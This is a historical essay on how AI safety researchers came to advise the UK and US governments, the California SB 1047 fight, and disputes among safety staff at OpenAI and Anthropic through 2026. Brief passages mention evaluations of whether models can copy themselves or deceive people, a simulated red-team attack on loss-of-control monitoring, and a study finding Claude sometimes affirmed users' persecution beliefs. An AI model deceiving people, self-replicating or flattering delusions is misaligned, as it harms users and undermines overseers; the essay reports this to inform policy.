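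Karnofsky, who had once criticized the Singularity Institute, responded to the year's events by taking three months' leave from Open Philanthropy in the spring of 2023 to work full-time on AI safety (Open Philanthropy, 2023). He started with standards that might keep companies from deploying dangerous systems, and he did not go back to running the foundation.

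## How researchers came to advise governments, 2023–2024

Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts whose knowledge policymakers need. Its members share beliefs about how their subject works and what counts as good evidence, and they want roughly the same policy. The nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 are a well-known case. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to people who work on AI. He included many people outside AI safety, such as the campaigners against autonomous weapons and the Google employees who protested against their company's work for the Pentagon. To judge their prospects he used five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, that make experts more likely to persuade a government:

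- The issue is uncertain and prominent, so officials want advice.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand what they want.
- The subject is technical, there are respected numbers about it, and the experts' goals suit the institutions they hope to influence.
- The experts arrive early, or while technical officials are still handling the matter.
- They are credible, and more united and certain than the people arguing against them.

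In 2020, Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought AI researchers met these conditions fairly well. He expected their access to last, but he also expected the subject to become less new and more political, and warned that the "window of influence may be shrinking". ChatGPT then made the subject feel new again. In the months after the extinction statement, safety researchers dealt mostly with ministers and technical officials who wanted their help, and they did well, though they did worse when a proposal they supported went through a legislature.

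### One researcher among 1,500 civil servants

Britain acted first. In April 2023 Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, having been recruited by the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. When he arrived, he was the only frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 staff. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, to chair a new taskforce. It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and had initial funding of £100 million. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and Donelan.

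Hogarth tracked his recruitment by his researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he announced a total of more than 50 years after eleven weeks. The total had reached 150 by the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023). It doesn't measure what the government had learned, but it does show that ministers thought they lacked people with this experience.

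Many of the recruits came from organisations familiar to readers of LessWrong: DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety, Russell's centre in Berkeley and the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research. David Krueger, whose fellow students in Montreal had once looked at him as though he were mad, helped plan the research. Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the advisory board, whose other members included the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

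The taskforce could also use existing tests. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that Christiano had started and that later became METR, had examined models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for signs that they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Few people outside the safety community had built such tests, because few others had expected to need them. In the summer of 2023, a minister who wanted to know whether a chatbot might become dangerous had few people to ask, and most of them were already worried that it might.

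That short list also troubled critics. In a 2024 ethnography of the community, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues traced the community's influence to close networks and shared jargon, noted how much it relied on trust and reputation, and warned of an intellectual monoculture. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites Laurie Clarke's Politico article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" in support of its view that existential risk often "eclipsed" the material harms of corporate AI in policy fights. The taskforce did hire more widely than these criticisms suggest. Its first partners included a cybersecurity firm, Trail of Bits, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on new ways of governing technology. But Hogarth described the taskforce's mission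 as evaluating risk "at the frontier of AI", which does not cover problems such as bias in an ordinary hiring program.

### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced in June that Britain would hold a global summit on AI. The extinction statement had been published only days earlier, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers "were in a state of panic" at the time. Over the following months, more than 50 experts contributed to a paper on frontier AI by GO-Science, the government's science office, which thanked them for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines". Shortly before the summit, the government published previously classified information about the risks of AI.

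The summit was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and opened with demonstrations by the taskforce's researchers. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counts 28 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China and the European Union. They agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Sunak and Donelan turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a longer-term body with a larger mission and the first of several such government bodies.

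The countries also commissioned a report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as chair and the British institute as secretariat. Representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations held their first meeting on it early in 2024. Chairing the report gave Bengio a different kind of influence from signing open letters. He had to review the existing literature while a panel of government representatives looked on, so he had less freedom to voice his own fears, but officials got a document they could cite without siding with a campaign.

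Even Yann LeCun welcomed the new institute. He said the field was in "dire need of reliable data" and complained of wild speculation and dubious studies. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman also praised it. People who disagreed about whether AI could cause extinction could all support testing because each could expect the results to prove the others wrong, whereas a pause in development would have required them to agree on the risk first.

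Testing also suited civil servants. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the safety community's success in policy partly to evaluations that produce numbers and partly to proposals that officials can add to existing rules without rewriting them. This closely fits Cross's condition about technical subjects, and it helps explain why governments adopted the community's tests much faster than its calls for a slowdown.

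### Testing by invitation

In the summer of 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might get some good people but would probably never get someone like Geoffrey Irving. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. He is best known for debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge answers too difficult to check alone. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the institute, and started in April 2024. One reason he gives in *Why I joined AISI* is that coordination is important and short of resources. Jade Leung, who had worked on safety protocols at OpenAI, had already joined.

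By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had started to test companies' models before release. Its staff worked on four questions:

- Does the model make it meaningfully easier to carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon?
- How does it affect the people who use it, and society more widely?
- Can it copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models when it acts with little supervision?
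- Can an attacker get round its safeguards?

The institute's staff could test a model when the company gave them access, report what they found and advise on remedies. If they found something alarming and the company wanted to launch anyway, they could warn ministers but could not stop the launch. Hogarth had said that neutral outsiders had to develop the tests because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework", but under the Bletchley arrangement the companies still decided how much access the testers got.

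Irving describes the work in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote when he was about to leave the institute in 2026. In his first few days, colleagues asked him to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that companies made at the next summit. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and later about 80% on broader advice across the institute's research teams. Some of his favourite meetings brought machine-learning researchers together with lawyers and civil servants to work out how the government should deal with AI.

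He also explains why some risks were much easier to test than others. Companies broadly agreed about how somemight misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they had built safeguards that the institute's staff could try to break. There was no such agreement about how AI systems might escape human control, and no developer had defences against it when the institute began its research. The institute therefore had one team simulate the defences and another attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of the kind it simulated, but in 2024 the evidence was thinnest on loss of control, the risk that had brought many of these researchers into the field.

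Irving says he saw many cases in which technical research informed important policy choices. Most of them happened behind the scenes, and he offers only his word for those. He was also trying to recruit his successor, which gave him a reason to make the job sound attractive. The Seoul episode is more specific, and it makes his claim believable on a small scale, because a researcher who knew what a sentence would mean in practice was there while officials were still drafting it.

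When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed serious research needed a company's models and computers. He now calls this "a bad take". He writes that company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers might find others that work. He found that officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results, which eased friction with the rest of government. The scope for useful action seemed to him to shrink for a time, then grow again. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

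He was still worried about the larger problem despite his access to senior officials. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, he said it was already time to slow AI development. He thought a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people.

### A measurement agency gets an effective altruist

The American institute began in November 2023 under an executive order from President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency whose scientists specialise in measurement. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million to establish it, a small fraction of what Britain had given Hogarth.

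The same day, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano was a strong candidate by ordinary standards. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, helped develop the method of training AI on human judgements, and started the group whose tests the British were using. Some staff objected to his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which they feared would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also complained that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had rushed him through the hiring process.

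VentureBeat based its report of a revolt on at least two anonymous sources and did not say how many people had made the threat. In April Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety. Ars Technica then looked for public signs that NIST staff might leave over the appointment and found none, but the Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so some may have left without announcing it.

The worry behind the report deserves more attention than the threat, because NIST's scientists had earned their reputation through careful measurement and the new institute was supposed to evaluate dangers that had not yet occurred. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the executive order's work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But he also said he fully understood the scientists' apprehension, and hoped Raimondo would reconsider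 if the appointment meant losing NIST's best people. Belfield's framework treats fit with an institution's existing norms as a source of influence, and Christiano's support from his new colleagues was much less obvious than his support from Raimondo.

According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his duties were to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to contribute guidance on testing and reducing risks. Like his British counterparts, he could not block a model's release.

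Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already criticised NIST in December 2023 for planning research grants without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, a large think tank led by Jason Matheny, who had ties to effective altruism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. In April 2024 Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, a funder, for another think tank, the Carnegie Endowment (Berger 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*).

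### The fellows in Congress

Company executives had the easiest access to Congress. Altman testified there in May 2023, met dozens of lawmakers and argued that the government should license powerful models. In September Schumer began holding listening sessions on AI, and critics complained that he was seeking advice mainly from executives who stood to profit.

Committee staff spend far more time with lawmakers than a witness does, but most of them knew little about AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service offered to send people who did. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then at a Georgetown think tank, where he met technical experts who wanted to work in policy but had no way to enter the field. He explained the scheme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks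 of part-time training in how policy works, then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than an AI company would have paid them, and recent graduates earned $70,000.

Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and provided nearly $3 million for its 2022 class. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes an October 2023 Politico investigation, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Each of Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for AI, and his fellow had come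 straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

Politico's sources complained that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had links to Anthropic and to OpenAI, to which it had committed $30 million in 2017. Both complaints could be true, even though people who fear AI companies seem unlikely to lobby for them. Supporters of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use, told Axios (2024) that a licensing regime would shut out many developers. If so, someone who supported licensing out of fear of catastrophe could still help OpenAI.

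Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He also said that people who had worked for the big AI companies were sometimes quite critical of them. One fellow helped run a government programme of free Covid tests, and others studied bias in AI tools or biotechnology in Russia. The Washington Examiner counted nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress where Horizon has placed fellows. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. When critics renewed the charge in 2025, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised.

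These answers deal well with the suggestion that fellows followed orders, but less well with the objection of Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. A donor who pays for one kind of expert affects the advice Congress gets, even if nobody gives an instruction. The effect can last. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to recommend Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

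How much the fellows influenced policy is unknown. The Washington Examiner reported one case in which a fellow may have had influence. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Others in Washington wanted chip controls for other reasons, chiefly concern about China, so the bill might well have been the same without the fellow.

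### The lobbyists catch up

Companies also hired more people to talk to Congress. In Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, the consumer group counts the federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in a year:

| Year | Lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |

Many of them represented clients with no view on extinction, so the table overstates the opposition to AI safety, but it still gives a sense of scale. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known in Congress.

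Technology companies wanted different things from government. OpenAI and Anthropic had visited Washington early, and by February 2024 open-source companies were complaining that their rivals had already had too much say. In May, after the Senate published a report on AI, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator told Axios (2024) that they were stepping up their visits to lawmakers. Safety researchers had faced little organised opposition when they explained AI to officials in 2023. They now had well-funded opponents who also employed engineers and could claim to be experts.

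ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press the industry's campaign had worked, citing the lack of movement on any bill to regulate AI. This inaction is weak evidence on its own, because Congress often fails to pass bills that hardly anyone lobbies against. California is a better test because both houses of its legislature passed a bill to regulate AI.

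### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general, and be able to switch off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held developers liable if one of these models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The harms included cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. These duties would have been mandatory, unlike the promises made at Bletchley.

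The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May, but opposition in Silicon Valley then grew. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the opponents. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision fifteen months after telling Congress that regulation was "essential". In August Wiener responded to the industry's advice by removing from the bill a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. Bustamante's vote counts show that these concessions did not win the opponents over. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, but when it returned to the Senate, the votes against it rose from one to nine.

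Some opponents thought the bill was about science fiction. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it covered, and that the question was whether to let large models make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. The argument was shrewd because a legislator could vote for the bill without believing anything about superintelligence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to cover. It would have imposed strict standards on a large model doing something trivial and left out a small, specialised model that might be just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security.

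Size is a crude measure of danger, as Newsom said, but before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will need, whereas its dangerous abilities may become clear only afterwards. Rules based on how people use a model also do little about one that is dangerous whatever its intended use. Newsom did not answer these points or propose another threshold. He asked for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science", and gave the US AI Safety Institute's forthcoming guidance as an example of the right approach.

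Governor Newsom cited the institute where Christiano worked as a reason to veto SB 1047, a bill that other safety advocates had campaigned for. The institute's guidance could inform companies and officials but not replace the bill's legal duties. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world".

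Cross's conditions explain much of the difference between Bletchley and Sacramento. In Britain, the researchers had helped officials set up something new before anyone had organised against it. In California, they needed votes and a governor's signature for a law that would bind some of the state's most valuable companies, which had their own experts. Newsom also wanted firmer evidence before he would accept legal duties, whereas a few test results had been enough to persuade a British minister to pay for more tests. He turned to a new group of academics and other experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that he asked them to help California develop "workable guardrails".

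## Safety staff inside the AI companies, 2023 to mid-2026

Government testers could not block a release, and SB 1047 never became law. Much of the responsibility for withholding a dangerous model therefore fell to the companies' own employees.

Safety staff had several kinds of power. Executives gave safety teams a research budget and a share of the company's computing time. The computing time often mattered more, because an experiment on a large model needs the same scarce chips as the next product. Some releases had to pass a safety review, and the reviewers could delay them. At OpenAI, people who worried about catastrophe also sat on the board, which could dismiss the chief executive. Any employee could also leave or threaten to leave. Most of the evidence about how these powers work comes from OpenAI, partly because its staff quarrelled in public and partly because several of them had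 to testify in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### Five days without Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board kept control when the company added a for-profit arm. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in November 2018, had believed this structure could resist pressure from investors, according to her testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the structure relied on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep the directors informed.

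In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, later learned that the committee had approved only one. This account appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. If it is right, the committee had a formal say over releases, but the directors could not enforce its decisions because they didn't know what it had decided.

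In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who had concerns of his own, wrote the directors a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". On 17 November the board fired Altman and gave the public few details. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Altman returned within a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

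The directors used the strongest formal power that anyone concerned about safety held at an AI company, but employees forced them to reverse their decision in five days by threatening to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

Toner gave her fullest public account the following May. She said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024) that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she added. According to PYMNTS, she also said in the interview that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that an independent review had found Altman's dismissal was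 not based on concerns about product safety or security.

Taylor's answer conflicts with Toner's account less than it seems to. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. She complained that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, about safety or anything else. A reviewer could accept that complaint without finding that a dangerous product was behind it.

At the 2026 trial, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all described a pattern of dishonesty by Altman. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Altman called himself honest and trustworthy. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he had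 not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, Semafor reports, so it did not settle who was telling the truth. The three former directors' similar testimony is good evidence that they sincerely distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence about each incident, since all three had been on the losing side of the conflict with him.

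After the directors left, different people were in a position to question Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### A fifth of the computing power

Some safety researchers also lost their protector, Sutskever, as a result of the board fight. In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a team called Superalignment, which he led with the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling a superintelligence. The company admitted it had no solution to this problem. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

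The Superalignment team never got anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen anonymous sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It received a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

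Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept the team short of chips until 2026 without breaking its promise. The promise also covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would have shrunk with each new purchase.

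In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than they are. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board fight. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had struggled from the start. In that case, executives had been refusing its requests even while Sutskever, its leader, sat on the board, and his loss of influence explains less of the shortage. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name.

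Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that its research had become increasingly difficult. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said the company would concentrate on rigorously testing the models it was developing and give less weight to theories about future ones. Aaron Holmes of The Information saw some merit in the change. His article, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasts researchers who work within the wider research arm with a "cloistered" team, though he also thinks critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit beside the people building a model can find its faults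 earlier. But they are also easier to reassign when a launch is late, and tests of today's models do not directly answer the question the team was set up to study.

Leike's departure moved part of the research to a competitor. *The Breaking Point* (2025) quotes his announcement on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission". His public complaint also prompted people to look into the 20% promise, and Kahn's article appeared four days later. The immediate result at OpenAI was the end of the team.

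OpenAI dissolved other teams too. Campbell belonged to one called AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. Its members were particularly worried that a few companies might end up controlling most of the technology. Late in 2024 she learned that the team would be dissolved. OpenAI offered its members the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. When OpenAI's lawyer asked her about the company's need for computing power, she agreed that commercial products required a lot of it but said the mission did not necessarily require that much.

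### What it cost to criticise OpenAI

Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their vested equity, shares they had already earned. OpenAI told departing employees that they would forfeit these shares unless they signed an agreement, which included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause). According to the Vox report that made the terms public, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. This secrecy helped the arrangement last, since people who had signed could not warn their colleagues.

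Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 after he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", as he told Vox. On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c called this a public service, suggested that donors reward it, and asked Kokotajlo how much he had given up. He thought it was at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the lost shares as part of that net worth.

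Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was also still bound by the confidentiality promise he had made when he joined.

One of Kokotajlo's readers asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. Another thought that signing such an agreement with a leading AI company should probably disqualify a person from leading anything in AI safety, so Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the shares. A third had signed several ordinary secrecy agreements with OpenAI and saw no harm in them, but objected to secret promises not to criticise, because others might take the signer's silence for approval. This is a particular problem in AI safety because officials and donors often ask former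 employees whether a company can be trusted, and they could not tell which ones were free to answer.

After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that within days Vox obtained documents containing such terms, signed by Altman and other executives. The signatures do not prove that he lied, since chief executives do sign papers they have not read closely, but they make it hard to blame the provision on someone junior.

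OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. If OpenAI keeps to this, Kokotajlo has not lost his shares. His departure had the best-documented effect of any in this period, and he could not have achieved it by staying quietly in his job or by leaving on the company's terms.

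### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others asked for wider protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have information about their systems' dangers that nobody outside has, and only weak obligations to share it with governments. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried the signatories was legal because no legislature had regulated it yet.

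They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- It will set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

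The last principle is the most demanding for companies, and the signatories limited it. They agreed that people should never release more confidential information than necessary, and should use an anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

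Kokotajlo told the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", but the letter describes no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* takes its title from this omission. The signatories could reply that they wrote the letter because confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details, but readers still had to take the danger on trust.

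It is hard to credit the letter with a definite change in how companies behave. OpenAI had already withdrawn the equity threat. It had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, but The Decoder notes that Altman sat on the committee, so it fell short of the independent organisation the signatories had in mind. The signatories did become used to acting together. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them comment on Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune reports that in their brief they accused the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had both signed the 2024 letter, were among those who later signed a public letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure.

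### Two resignations in one week

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI. News reports often grouped their departures together, and CNN described a wave of researchers "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out", but the two had quite different reasons for leaving.

Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI, working on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she resigned the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she wrote that she did not think advertising was immoral and expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules on labelling and on keeping ads out of the answers. She was worried about what would come later. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses,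 marriages and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and a company that earns money from those conversations has a growing incentive to relax its own rules. She thought Facebook had already weakened its privacy promises in this way.

She proposed alternatives. Businesses that use AI for work employees once did could pay a surcharge that keeps the service cheap for everyone else. If OpenAI did sell ads, a board of independent experts and users' representatives could have binding power over which conversations the company used to target them. Or users could put their data in a cooperative, as members of the Swiss organisation MIDATA do with their medical records. Her argument is about how a company makes its money, not about extinction or loss of control, and is the kind that critics of the 2023 pause letter might have welcomed.

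Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since it started in 2025. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) prints his farewell letter to colleagues in full. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at Anthropic and in society generally. He made no specific accusation. He came nearest to a complaint when he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but he did not say what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside. He praised his colleagues' kindness and integrity and said he hoped to study poetry. He then announced a "period of silence" in *Why I Left Anthropic*.

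Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The correction was fair, given how some headlines described him, but it did not address what he had written about pressure in his letter, which readers could interpret to support almost any view of Anthropic.

Two other events at OpenAI added to the impression of an exodus. The company disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote the goal of AGI that benefits everyone. Its firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, also became public. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders could not tell who was right,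 and they had the same problem when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that October.

The resignations drew considerable publicity but led to no documented change at either company. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm to society, and that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". Congress did take notice of Jacob Coxon's resignation that September.

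### Whether to stay

Sharma's farewell letter contains some of the best evidence for working inside an AI company. He had developed defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism and put them into production, which an outsider could not have done. He had also written one of the first safety cases. Shortly before he left, he and his co-authors published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They found that Claude sometimes confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, and that it scripted personal messages which users appeared to send word for word. These findings reflected badly on Anthropic's product, and few people outside the company could have obtained the conversations.

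Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic's safety staff early in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, at a time when others were leaving OpenAI. He wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and added, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!" If he is right about the danger, it matters a great deal who holds that job, and a company whose worried employees have all resigned will give it to somebody less worried.

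When Leike resigned, he told his colleagues in a parting message that they could change OpenAI's culture, and added, "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024). He did not tell them to follow him. He seems to have thought that he could do no more there but that others still could. Those views are consistent, but he was asking his former colleagues to succeed with less authority than he had had.

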